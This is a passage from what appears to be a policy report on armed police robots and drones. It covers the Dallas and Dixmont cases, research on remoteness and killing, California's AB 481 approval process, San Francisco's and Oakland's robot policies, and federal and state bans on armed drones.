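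Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law, took a similar view when interviewed for *Why It's Legal for Police to Kill With a Robot* (Roberts, 2016). He thought people were uneasy because they expect police to kill with guns, and that a knife or a dropped anvil would have unsettled them in the same way.

Stanley (2016) reached much the same legal conclusion in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, which often opposes the police in court. He wrote that it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a robot, a gun or a fist. In each case the person must have posed an imminent threat, and lethal force must have been a reasonable last resort. He made an exception for weapons that cause extreme suffering or are so unreliable that they are likely to hurt bystanders, and chemical weapons would meet both criteria.

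These arguments are compatible with most of Wanebo's, since his factors depend on time and not on the device. But a remote device can change the facts a judge weighs. Suppose a man in a bedroom raises a pistol. An officer in the doorway may have to shoot him to stay alive, while an officer watching from the street through a robot's camera can let him shoot the robot. The man has done the same thing in both cases, but he has endangered only the officer in the doorway. Dorf's argument works for choosing between two ways of killing someone whom police may already kill, but whether they may kill him can depend on where they are.

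Soon after Dallas, Joh raised a related problem in *Policing Police Robots* (2016). Courts forgive some mistaken shootings because frightened people have to judge quickly, and in practice courts give great weight to an officer's stated fear for her life. A robot feels no fear, so Joh asked whether the law should let it use force in fewer circumstances than a person. Her article is mainly about future robots that make some of their own decisions. She supported banning them from deciding to use force until there are policies on control, security and accountability. She also doubted that human approval would be much of a safeguard if the person approving couldn't understand how the machine had reached its decision.

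The Dallas robot made no decisions, so the fear that matters in that case is the fear its operators felt. They may well have been afraid for their colleagues, but they were not facing Johnson's rifle themselves.

The commentators who defended the Dallas killing as legal still worried about what might follow. Calo said that using lethal robots in routine stops would make it easier to escalate and leave officers less aware of their surroundings. Stanley feared that police would overuse armed robots as they became cheaper. He worried even more about robots with less-lethal weapons, because police would think less was at stake. By the end of 2016, he reported, vendors were citing Dallas in pitches for robots designed to kill. Many departments already had the means to improvise an armed robot. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the Defense Department transferred 479 bomb-disposal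 robots to police between 2006 and 2014.

### When someone attacks the robot

Johnson shot at the robot before it killed him. If he had shot at an officer in the hallway, she could almost certainly have lawfully shot back. But the constitutional test for deadly force depends on a threat to a person, and a robot is property.

Prosecutors have made the same distinction. Calo described a suspect who fired a shotgun at a police robot and faced a charge of resisting arrest instead of assault. He added that in some states the charge might be vandalism or destruction of property.

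Joh reasons that if robots are merely property, police robots shouldn't be allowed to defend themselves against people. But she thinks this classification is uncertain, because some scholars already compare cruelty to robots with cruelty to animals. She suggests that a robot might use proportionate, non-lethal force to avoid destruction if a human authorizes it, but even the comparison with animals wouldn't justify killing a person to save a robot.

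An attack on a robot can still be evidence of danger to people. A man who shoots one has shown that he has a working gun and will fire it at what the police send in. If officers are behind the robot or a hostage is in the next room, that could help justify force to protect them. If nobody else is within range, he has damaged expensive equipment, and police can arrest him for it later. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department paid about $300,000 for its robot, but a high price doesn't make property damage a threat to life. If it did, police could create grounds for killing a barricaded man by driving a robot at him until he shot it.

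### Explosives that did more than police intended

In 2018, police in Dixmont, Maine, used a robot to deliver an explosive meant to open a wall, not to kill the man inside. The Bangor Daily News reconstructed the standoff from police reports and interviews.

Michael Grendell, 61, had been behaving strangely for some time. On June 27 he shot at a close friend's truck and house. The friend was afraid the police would shoot Grendell, so he waited until the next day to call them. He told them he wanted to get Grendell help. When officers arrived that afternoon, Grendell came out in his underwear, asked if they were the "real police" and went back inside. Negotiators failed to persuade him to surrender.

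At 5:15 the next morning, police drove an armored vehicle up to the house and smashed a window with a pole to see in. Grendell began shooting and kept firing occasional rounds for about four hours without hitting anyone. The officers couldn't tell where in the house the shots were coming from, so the bomb team planned to bring down a wall.

The team considered putting the charge outside the house but decided to try to place it inside, to reduce the danger to officers. Grendell shot the robot when it reached a window. Police had already planned to detonate the charge even if he disabled the robot, and they detonated it at 9:20. The explosion destroyed the ground floor, and the upper floor fell onto the foundation. Grendell climbed out of the wreckage with a baseball bat, dropped it and picked up a rifle. Officers ordered him to put the rifle down, then shot him in the face and torso, but he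 survived.

An explosion inside an occupied house creates a substantial risk of death, so it is deadly force even when police are aiming at a wall. Grendell's lawyer believed his client had saved his own life by stopping the robot at the window. The head of the state police called the explosives a last resort but didn't disclose what kind they were or whether his officers had expected the house to collapse.

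Dixmont is harder to defend than Dallas under Wanebo's factors. Police had been there for almost twenty hours, they had told the neighbors to leave or take shelter, and Grendell hadn't killed anyone. The best argument for the police is that he was shooting at them and they couldn't see from where. Since *Barnes*, a judge could also consider that he started shooting at police only after they broke his window.

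The case settled, so no judge had to decide the question. Grendell had sued 18 members of the state police and one member of the attorney general's office for $120 million, claiming injuries that included hearing loss and cognitive damage. The Bangor Daily News reported that he settled for $400,000 in November 2020, and that Maine law caps awards against public bodies and their employees at that amount. Because of the cap, the amount is weak evidence of how strong his case was.

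Philadelphia police had misjudged an explosive with much worse results on May 13, 1985. They were trying to remove members of MOVE, a Black radical group, from a row house, and an officer in a helicopter dropped a bomb on the roof to destroy a bunker there. The bomb started a fire, which officials let burn in the hope that it would destroy the bunker. The fire killed eleven people, five of them children, and destroyed 61 houses.

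In both Dixmont and Philadelphia, police chose part of a building as the target and badly underestimated what the explosive would do to everything around it. Tear gas carries a similar risk. In 2011, police in Tennessee accidentally started a fire when they sent a robot carrying tear gas into a house. To judge whether to approve a charge meant to open a wall, a commander needs to know what else it might do, how confident the technicians are in their estimate, and who is inside.

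### Experiments on distance and harm

Another concern, raised by an expert quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is that force becomes easier to use the further officers are from it and its consequences. Psychologists have tested a modest version of this idea with ladybugs.

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues ran what they described as the first experiment to show that remoteness can increase killing. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the 2017 study, in which 317 students operated a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs. The researchers chose ladybugs because people often think of them as cute or lucky. Each student had ten and had to kill at least two, but the machine was fake and no ladybugs died.

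Some students sat two feet from the machine, and the rest operated it from another room over a video link. The students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs. The researchers told half of the remote students that the machine was in the same building and the other half that it was across the country, but this made no significant difference. If the same is true of police, an officer operating a robot from the next stairwell might feel as detached as one in another city.

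*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a new group of students and analyzed the results for 205 of them. Remote students killed an average of 4.96 ladybugs beyond the required two, compared with 4.37 for those in the same room, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The researchers had planned a sample that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

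The remote students did feel less bad about the killing. Their negative emotion averaged 5.06 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 for the others (p = 0.003). Students who felt worse also tended to kill fewer ladybugs, so distance may weaken the feelings that hold people back. But the researchers measured those feelings only after the task, so they can't be sure which came first. The 2017 experiment had found the reverse: a significant difference in killing but not in negative emotion.

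Both experiments were very different from a police standoff. The researchers had told the students that killing the insects was useful, and the students didn't have to decide whether killing a person was justified.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. In the best-known version, participants could hear the victim but not see him, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions with a total of 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the maximum. Physical proximity to the victim was one of eight factors that affected whether people obeyed. The individual versions were small, and they tested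 obedience to an experimenter, not the judgment of trained officers.

Dorf doubted that distance makes killing easier. He pointed out in Verdict that drone operators may see their targets more clearly than bomber pilots do, and that killers in the Rwandan genocide murdered huge numbers of people with machetes and clubs. Rwanda shows that people can kill at close range, but distance might still make it easier for someone who would otherwise hesitate. Seeing clearly may not remove the effect of distance either, since the remote students in the 2017 experiment could see and hear the machine.

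Evidence from drone crews is also hard to interpret. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites research in which 4% of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with estimates of 12% to 17% for veterans of close combat. The veterans had been in danger, so their higher rate may have little to do with how close they were to the people they killed.

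Remote tools separate officers from the people they hurt, but they also protect officers from danger. The ladybug experiments tested only the separation, because the students were safe in both rooms. Experiments on danger suggest that safety could make officers more careful. In two studies described in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, participants had to shoot an opponent who drew a gun but hold fire if he drew a phone. Under threat of an electric shock, they shot faster and, in the larger study, made more mistakes when they should have held fire.

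Danger can also worsen officers' aim. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes a study in which shooting accuracy fell from about 85% to 80% when participants faced return fire. None of these experiments compared officers at the scene with officers working remotely through a screen, so they can't show whether detachment or calm would matter more in a real standoff.

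### Several people behind one explosion

An officer who fires a gun usually makes the final decision alone. In Dallas, Brown asked for a plan and his officers designed it. He approved it away from the scene, relying on other people's accounts of the hallway, and the bomb squad carried it out on his order. Each of them could have assumed that someone else had thought hardest about whether Johnson had to die.

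Distance also limits what each person knows. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's argument that people who fight remotely don't fully know the possible outcomes of their actions. Stanley makes the more practical point that a remote operator lacks the all-round awareness of an officer on the scene. A poor signal can reduce that awareness further, so the operator may misread the situation or hit the wrong person.

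Dividing the work among several people makes it harder to assign blame afterward. Someone who sues officers under § 1983 generally has to show what each of them personally did, and Grendell's suit named nineteen people. Joh expects the problem to grow as robots become more autonomous, because the manufacturer and the software engineer could also be at fault.

Involving more people can also create more chances to stop an attack. Dorf's two steps leave time between sending the robot and detonating the charge, when someone can check the camera and call off the attack. Police in Dixmont made less use of that time by planning to detonate even if Grendell disabled the robot. A department could preserve this chance to stop by requiring one named commander to confirm, immediately before detonation, that the reasons for the plan still hold.

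### What police do with the extra time

Officers who are safe can wait, which is why Joh thinks robots could make arrests less dangerous for suspects as well as police. Police have used robots to deliver pizza and cell phones during standoffs and to talk with people through two-way speakers.

But a robot also makes it safer for police to attack. The Congressional Research Service asks whether this gives them an incentive to kill an armed suspect instead of working toward a peaceful end. The same concern came up when San Francisco's supervisors voted on armed robots in 2022. Officers who aren't in danger have no need to kill in self-defense, but they also no longer have to hold back to protect themselves. Dallas police were protected well enough to negotiate with Johnson for hours, and the robot then let them kill him without crossing the hallway.

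Two months later, Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies were in the seventh hour of a standoff with a man with a rifle who was lying in a dip in an open field. As Wanebo recounts, they distracted him with loudspeakers and a low-flying helicopter while a robot drove up behind him and took the rifle with its claw. He quickly surrendered. The robot was an Andros, the product line that the Congressional Research Service says was used in Dallas.

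## Approving equipment and fixing its purposes in advance

Police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman in Dallas and a similar one to disarm a man in Los Angeles County. A court could judge either use only afterward. California's AB 481, which took effect in January 2022, requires elected officials to decide in advance what local police may do with such a machine. British ministers also decide in advance, but they approve weapons for the whole country after scientists and doctors have assessed them.

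### What counts as military equipment

The State of California's *Government Code Section 7070* defines fifteen categories of "military equipment", including armored vehicles, explosive breaching tools, tear gas, beanbag launchers and assault weapons. The California Department of Justice has told agencies that equipment can qualify even if it didn't come from the military and doesn't resemble anything soldiers use. San Francisco calls the same items "law enforcement equipment" instead.

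The category for remotely piloted vehicles doesn't mention weapons, so it includes unarmed robots and camera drones. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have narrowed the category to weaponized vehicles, but the text in force since January 2025 has no such limit. The narrower version would have exempted drones that departments use only to search for missing people. But Dallas police armed their robot during a standoff, and a law limited to weaponized vehicles might not have covered the robot until then.

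Lawmakers did widen another category by replacing the names of particular products, such as the Taser Shockwave, with "area denial electroshock devices", so a department can't avoid the law by buying a rival brand.

The definition excludes standard-issue service weapons below .50 caliber, and departments have argued over what counts as standard issue. According to the news site Mission Local (2022), San Francisco's first draft policy omitted 608 semi-automatic assault rifles, 64 machine guns and 15 submachine guns. The police added them after city supervisor Aaron Peskin objected, but later removed 375 of the rifles because the police chief considered them standard issue. Allyssa Victory, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, replied that regular officers don't walk around with assault rifles.

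A council may add equipment that it thinks needs more oversight. But the definition excludes general equipment that the federal Defense Logistics Agency, which handles surplus military property, neither prohibits nor controls. That probably rules out flashlights, even if a council wanted to include them.

### What the policy has to state

The agency drafts an equipment-use policy with an entry for each type of equipment. The table compares the statute's main requirements with the ground-robot entry in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*.

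| What the statute requires | San Francisco's entry for ground robots |
|---|---|
| Description, quantity, capabilities and expected lifespan | Seven models and 17 robots, five of them not working; 8 to 10 years |
| Purposes and authorized uses | Ground support and awareness of the scene; six permitted occasions, including warrants and suspicious devices |
| Initial and yearly cost | From $9,840 for a throwable robot to about $268,000 for the most expensive; $1,445 a year for maintenance |
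| Legal and procedural rules | Department orders on force, critical incidents, hazardous materials and bombs, plus a section of the city code |
| Training | A six-week FBI course on hazardous devices |
| Ways to ensure compliance | Operators log each use and report it to an assistant chief |

The policy must also explain how the public can complain or ask questions, and how the agency will answer in good time.

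San Francisco's policy on police robots defines authorized uses mostly by occasion: training, criminal apprehensions, critical incidents, exigent circumstances (emergencies that leave no time for normal procedure), warrants and suspicious devices. Apart from one sentence about deadly force, this part of the policy doesn't specify what a robot may do on those occasions. The same uses apply to a small robot that officers throw into a building for video and to one that can lift 85 pounds.

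The Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26*, in an unsigned and undated version, goes further by setting rules for each attachment. Operators may use a robot's claw to deliver food or a telephone, open doors and pick up objects, but they need direction from command staff before using it to touch a firearm or a suspected bomb. Officers may not use the claw as force on a person, though a footnote allows them to poke someone with it to get his attention or pull him out of danger. An operator can learn much more from these rules than from a list of occasions for using the robot, but to write them, someone at the department had to think through each tool.

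The statute also requires the manufacturer's description of each item. That is useful for a tear-gas launcher but not for a repurposed tool, because the manufacturer of a bomb-disposal robot wouldn't describe its use as a weapon.

### From draft to renewal

Police need approval before they buy, borrow or accept military equipment, or apply for a grant to pay for it. They also need approval before they work with another agency that brings such equipment into the city.

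The agency must post its draft online at least 30 days before a public hearing. The governing body, such as a city council, then takes up the draft in open session and hears public comment. It may adopt the policy only if it determines four things:

- No reasonable alternative to the equipment would keep officers and civilians as safe.
- The policy will safeguard the public's welfare, safety and civil rights.
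- Any purchase is reasonably cost-effective.
- Past use complied with the policy then in force, or the agency has corrected the violations.

The statute requires a council to find that the equipment is necessary, but not that each of its uses is. A council can hardly deny that a bomb squad needs a robot, but that doesn't settle whether police need to kill people with one. The statute also requires little explanation of the findings. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) makes all four findings for the department's entire inventory in one sentence.

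Each year the agency reports how it used each type of equipment and why, along with complaints, violations, costs and quantities. It must hold a public meeting within 30 days of releasing the report. The governing body then votes on renewal. If a type of equipment no longer meets the standards, the body must refuse to renew its authorization or require changes to the policy.

For equipment they already owned, police had to begin the approval process by May 1, 2022. If the governing body hadn't approved a policy within 180 days of receiving it, the police had to stop using the equipment until it did. San Francisco's department submitted its draft in May and got final approval in mid-December. Unless a revised draft restarted the 180-day period, it ended before the board's first vote, and the department should have stopped using its robots, armored vehicle and flashbangs for at least two weeks.

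AB 481 requires less of state agencies. The Highway Patrol, for instance, must write and publish a policy and send a copy to the governor, but it doesn't need an elected body's approval or have to report annually.

The statute sets no penalty of its own, but it requires each policy to describe any legally enforceable sanctions. San Francisco's ordinance disclaims liability for damages if the city breaches it. *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025), by the ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee, argues that a locality that fails to comply can't legally use the equipment and may be liable if it uses it anyway.

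### Uses that nobody has approved

AB 481 requires approval before police use equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". A use that the policy leaves out is therefore forbidden until the governing body approves it. Constitutional law doesn't require such approval. In *Scott v. Harris*, the Supreme Court thought it irrelevant whether a deputy had permission to ram a car, as long as ramming it was reasonable.

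The statute has no exception for emergencies. Dallas police thought of using an explosive during the standoff and did so less than an hour later. A California department with the same idea would not have time to post a new policy for 30 days and wait for the council to meet.

Much depends on how broadly the department has described the uses it wants. San Francisco's list would allow police to send a robot to a standoff with a gunman, because that is surely a critical incident and probably also an exigent circumstance. If the policy didn't mention force, a department lawyer could argue that the council had approved anything the robot did there that complied with the ordinary rules on force. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that tracks these policies, suspected in 2022 that most of them left room for robots to use force.

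Oakland's order repeats the statutory default by banning any robot activity it doesn't list. Exigent circumstances are on the list, but a commander who relies on them must report the deployment to the police chief, who checks whether it complied with the policy.

### San Francisco's sentence on deadly force

San Francisco held 11 public hearings on its policy between May and December 2022, according to a presentation by the San Francisco Police Department (2023). Peskin, who chaired the Board of Supervisors' Rules Committee, told Mission Local that the police department's original draft did not address whether robots could use lethal force.

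Peskin added the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any ..." A week later the department crossed it out in red and wrote instead that robots could be a deadly force option only if the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD". A risk can't really outweigh a force option, so it is hard to say when this condition would be met, though the department presumably meant that nothing else would work. Peskin accepted the new wording because the police had persuaded him that lethal force by robot might sometimes be the only option. The committee recommended the policy on November 14.

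The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) record that on November 29 the full board voted 9 to 2 to replace the muddled phrase in the condition. Officers would have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation first, or evaluate them and conclude that they wouldn't work. The board also voted 11 to 0 that only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorize a robot to use deadly force. It then passed the ordinance 8 to 3, with Dean Preston, Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton opposed.

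Under this version, officers could meet the condition by considering alternatives without trying them. That makes sense when trying them is likely to get someone killed. It also resembles Wanebo's proposal that judges ask whether police considered non-lethal options, except that here a senior officer would ask beforehand.

San Francisco ordinances need two votes at separate meetings, and the board changed its mind before the second vote. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) attributes the change to pressure from activists. Supervisor Gordon Mar said he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities.

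On December 6, Peskin moved to delete the wording added the week before, and the motion passed 6 to 5. Deleting it would apparently have restored the police department's original sentence, because the board had approved the department's policy subject to that change. The supervisors unanimously rescinded that vote. Peskin then moved to delete the wording and add a new sentence: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option."

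Accounts of the second vote differ because the board voted more than once. Matt Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* that the vote was 8 to 3. The minutes of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors for that day show that this was the vote on adding the ban, with Matt Dorsey, Rafael Mandelman and Catherine Stefani against it. Five supervisors who had voted for the earlier version, including Peskin and Mar, switched to supporting the ban. The board then passed the ordinance containing the ban 11 to 0. It gave the ordinance final approval on December 13, 10 to 1, with only Dorsey opposed.

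The board also sent a copy of the ordinance containing only the rules on robots back to the Rules Committee, so it could reconsider the question later. The ban was still in the department's published policy in May 2026. On June 30, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to adopt *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026), which approved the police department's annual report and authorized continued use of the equipment.

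### What the ban leaves open

Peskin's original sentence, which the police struck out, would have banned robots from using any force against a person. The final version bans only deadly force, so a robot that releases pepper spray, for example, wouldn't violate it, although Stanley worried most about robots with less-lethal weapons.

Explosives are a harder case. The *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (San Francisco Police Department, 2022), issued two days after the first board vote, explained how the department might use such authority. The department had no plans to put guns on robots, but it said a robot could carry an explosive charge to breach a building with a violent person inside. The charge would "incapacitate or disorient" the person. The department classed this as intermediate force, or as a higher level if it caused serious injury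 or death.

That classification depends on the result, which nobody knows before the charge goes off. An officer could approve a charge as intermediate force and learn afterward that it was deadly, as the one in Dixmont could easily have been. If such charges were classified by risk instead, many would count as deadly force, and San Francisco's ban would cover them. The department's published policy still allows explosive breaching tools in encounters with barricaded suspects, and the sentence about robots doesn't explain how the two rules fit together.

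### Oakland's shotgun attachment

Oakland's police made a similar request that fall and withdrew it before the city council voted. The Intercept's *Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (2022) describes how the issue came up in a meeting with a subcommittee of the Police Commission, a civilian oversight body. Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz was explaining a disruptor, a robot attachment that uses a blank shotgun shell to break up suspected bombs, and mentioned that officers take care to load only blanks. Tu, a subcommittee member, asked whether a live round would fit.

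Daza-Quiroz answered that it would. He said the department didn't plan to use one, then described a gunman barricaded in a house where police couldn't reach him. When Tu proposed prohibiting live rounds, Daza-Quiroz objected, "because what if we need it for some situation later on?"

The department's preferred wording would have allowed lethal robots in "catastrophic, high-risk, high-threat, mass casualty events". Tu objected that terms such as "high-risk" were undefined. After weeks of negotiation, the police and the commission agreed to prohibit offensive use of robots against people, except to deliver pepper spray. Oakland's undated order reflects this agreement. It bans live rounds in the disruptor and bans using the disruptor as force against a person.

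Tu thought the police conceded because they were about to miss AB 481's deadline and could then have lost the use of all their robots. If she was right, the statute's default gave the commission leverage, because delay would have hurt the police more. Daza-Quiroz told The Intercept that the department was still researching the lethal option. But in KTVU's *Oakland police no longer considering getting robots armed with shotguns*, the department said that after talks with the chief it no longer wanted to explore that option.

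### Whether writing the option down helps

Police in both cities argued that catastrophes do happen, though rarely, and that officers should have an option ready. San Francisco's chief, William Scott, said mass violence was becoming more common. An Oakland lieutenant pointed out that the officers in Dallas surely hadn't expected to deliver a bomb by robot that day.

Writing an option into policy can also limit what police do. San Francisco's short-lived policy named the three people who could approve a killing and required officers to evaluate the alternatives. A department without a rule would have to decide during the crisis who had the authority, and it might not seriously consider alternatives such as tear gas.

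Neither department had done much to prepare, though. A San Francisco police spokesman told Mission Local that the department had no "specific plan in place" for using lethal force by robot. Oakland's police had never loaded a live round in the disruptor because they feared breaking a $3,000 attachment. Even with permission, a commander wouldn't have known whether the device would fire accurately or what a charge would do to the next apartment. A better proposal would have included a tested device, trained operators and an estimate of the danger to bystanders.

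Critics argued that putting the option in a written policy would encourage police to use it. "You have a hammer, everything looks like a nail," Tu told The Intercept, and Guariglia thought that remote control makes violence psychologically easier. Critics also worried that police would decide for themselves what counted as an emergency. Preston saw "zero showing of necessity" for the policy, according to ABC 17 News.

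Events in the two cities can't show whether permission increases use, as the critics claimed, because the permission never took effect in either one. San Francisco's police had never attacked anyone with a robot while the city had no rule on the subject, but at that time they had not yet asked for the power, named the officers who could use it or described an explosive charge in a press release.

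The critics are more persuasive when they object to vague wording. A department that gets approval to use a robot in "high-threat" events can use it in more situations than the council imagined, without asking again. Guariglia saw another advantage in San Francisco's ban, because any later compromise would start from a prohibition and would probably be stricter than the policy the board first passed.

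### Ministers and medical tests in Britain

In England and Wales, the Home Secretary, the national minister responsible for policing, approves new less-lethal weapons before police may use them. Police chiefs first explain what they need the weapon for. Government scientists test how well it works, and an independent committee of medical and scientific experts advises on the injuries it could cause. The minister then decides whether the benefits justify the risks.

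Approval can be refused, as it was for water cannon. After riots spread through English cities in 2011, police chiefs sought permission to use them. London's mayor, Boris Johnson, had the city buy three used vehicles from the German federal police in 2014, before permission had been decided. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, refused it in July 2015. She told Parliament that the jets could cause serious injuries, including spinal fractures, and that the old vehicles had dozens of faults. She also questioned their usefulness against fast-moving disorder and worried about public trust in the police. London never used the vehicles and eventually sold them for scrap.

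California's law lists water cannon as military equipment, so a police department there could not have bought the vehicles, or even sought the money, before it had approval. But a city council could approve them without a medical assessment. It would have to find that the policy safeguarded the public's safety, and it might have only the department's assurances to rely on. British-style tests would have helped officials in Oakland and San Francisco, who debated untried lethal uses of robots.

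The British system puts the decision further from the people affected. A minister decides for every police force in England and Wales, while Oakland residents could join a video meeting and hear a lieutenant answer questions about his own department's robot. The British system also focuses on weapons, so it is less suited to a robot that police turn into a weapon during a standoff. AB 481 covers that case by requiring approval for a new purpose, even when the city has owned the robot for ten years.

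### How well agencies comply

Councils that vote on renewal depend on what the police report. In October 2025, the ACLU of Northern California and the American Friends Service Committee found that about half of California's 58 county sheriffs had left some or all of their assault rifles out of their reports. Most of those sheriffs couldn't call the rifles standard issue, because they had many more officers than rifles.

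Some agencies count a rifle or launcher as used only when an officer fires it. Los Angeles police don't count public display of the equipment, which they call deployment. San Diego police keep separate counts of incidents in which officers brought out a gun and incidents in which they pointed one at someone. The statute doesn't define "use", so the groups' view that it includes carrying and displaying a weapon is an interpretation rather than a settled rule. Still, a council that sees only the number of shots fired can't tell how often officers point rifles at people.

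Some agencies held no community meeting, or held it before releasing the report that residents were supposed to discuss. Some governing bodies approved policies and reports without comment. By contrast, the Alameda County sheriff's office showed a draft report to the American Friends Service Committee, and Oakland's police showed theirs to members of the Police Commission.

Both groups campaign against police militarization, and apart from the missing rifles, their memo doesn't measure how often each of these failures occurs. It also can't show whether AB 481 has changed how often police use force. But poor reporting can hurt a department's chances of getting more equipment. KTVU's *Oakland Police Commission rejects 2nd BearCat* reports that the commission unanimously turned down a request for a second armored vehicle, amid concerns that included a lack of data on deployments.

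## Prohibiting some uses outright

San Francisco's ban on killing people with robots has no exceptions, even if a commander can show that the danger was extreme or that nothing else would have worked. AB 481 forbids police to use equipment for an unlisted purpose until the council considers it, but here the supervisors considered the purpose and refused it.

A flat prohibition is simple to enforce when people agree on what it covers. An investigator has to find out what the robot did, but not what the commander feared at the time. However, the ban still applies in the rare case where breaking it would save lives. It also shifts disputes to the wording, because a department that can't argue that a use was necessary has a strong incentive to argue that the device isn't a weapon or that the force isn't deadly.

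### The federal ban on armed drones

In 2015, a Connecticut teenager mounted a gun on a drone, and later a flamethrower. Rupprecht Law, an aviation lawyer's website, cites this as background to the laws that followed. Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without authorization from the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000.

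Congress borrowed its definition of a dangerous weapon from a criminal statute on weapons in federal buildings. The definition includes any device, material or substance used to cause, or readily capable of causing, death or serious bodily injury. The only exception is a pocketknife with a blade under two and a half inches. It doesn't matter what the object was made for, so the explosive that Dallas police put on their robot would be a dangerous weapon if it were attached to a drone.

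Such a broad definition also covers useful work. Rupprecht's examples include drones that start planned burns, burn debris off power lines or drop explosives to control avalanches. The FAA can authorize these jobs, and its *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) gives an email address for requests. But section 363 sets no criteria for authorization, so under that section alone, the agency could let a police department arm a drone without a vote by local elected officials.

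The ban applies only to aircraft. The Dallas robot drove down a hallway, so section 363 would not have prohibited the best-known killing by an American police robot. The ban also covers only operating an armed drone, not building or selling one. The Department of Justice's draft bill, the *Crime-Free and Secure Skies Act of 2022*, would have made it a crime to knowingly arm a drone.

It is less clear how section 363 applies to less-lethal weapons. Pepper spray seldom causes serious injury, so a drone that sprays it may be legal. A drone that fires a Taser is more likely to fall under the ban. Supporters of Taser drones for police are asking Congress for an easier way to get FAA authorization, which suggests they think the drones need authorization.

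### What state and local texts cover

Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), that Americans are realizing no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That is close to true of ground robots, on which Isaacs and colleagues found very little law in 2023, but too strong for drones. Besides the federal ban, they counted seven states that had addressed weapons on drones: Illinois, Kentucky, Maine, Minnesota, North Dakota, Utah and Virginia.

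Other lists name different states. The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law* cites a 2017 list of state bans that includes Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon and Vermont, and Rupprecht adds Florida. Together the lists give at least twelve states, though some of these laws may be aimed more at private owners than at police. The total may have grown since. Stateside's *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy* (2026) reports that 23 states had enacted new drone laws by June, although many of these may cover other matters, such as stopping hostile drones.

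The Illinois ban of 2023 covers pepper spray. Police there may not equip a drone with a firearm, a weaponized laser, an impact projectile, a chemical irritant or "any other lethal or non-lethal weapon". But because the ban is on weapons carried by a drone, a lawyer could argue that it doesn't apply when an officer deliberately flies an unarmed drone into someone's face.

A 2021 New York City bill would have covered that case, at least if the injury was likely to be serious. The bill was fifteen lines long, according to Wood, in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. It would have barred city police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, and from using any robot in a way substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Under the second prohibition, a prosecutor wouldn't have had to prove that the robot carried a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm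 Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model for other governments. The bill apparently didn't pass, since EFF credits San Francisco with the first such city ban, in 2022.

New York State has since adopted a drone law that also depends on risk, but it exempts police. Since August 25, 2026, it has been a misdemeanor to fly a drone in a way that recklessly creates a substantial risk of injury. The same offense covers knowingly flying a drone equipped to shoot, drop or spray something in a way that creates such a risk. The law doesn't apply to government employees, or people acting for a state or local government, when they act consistently with their duties, according to the New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Unlawful Use of a Drone and Law Enforcement Drone Mitigation Authority*.

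| Text | Machines | What it forbids | Who must obey | Deliberate collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 363 (federal, 2018) | Drones | Carrying anything readily capable of killing or seriously injuring | Anyone without FAA authorization | Probably allowed, unless the drone carries something dangerous |
| Illinois (2023) | Drones | Lethal and less-lethal weapons | Police | Probably allowed |
| San Francisco (2022) | Robots | Deadly force | City police | Forbidden if deadly |
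| New York City bill (2021) | Robots | Any weapon, and any use likely to kill or seriously injure | City police | Forbidden if likely to kill or seriously injure |
| New York State (2026) | Drones | Flying, or releasing objects, in ways that risk injury | Mainly private operators | Forbidden if it recklessly risks injury |

Most of these texts would not clearly cover how police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot in 2024. According to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*, the robot sprayed tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. The drone laws wouldn't apply to a ground robot. San Francisco's ban would apply only if pinning him created a substantial risk of death or serious injury, which would depend on the robot's weight and where it rested on him. The New York City bill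 might have covered the gas, if a robot that sprays it counts as armed.

### Bills that failed

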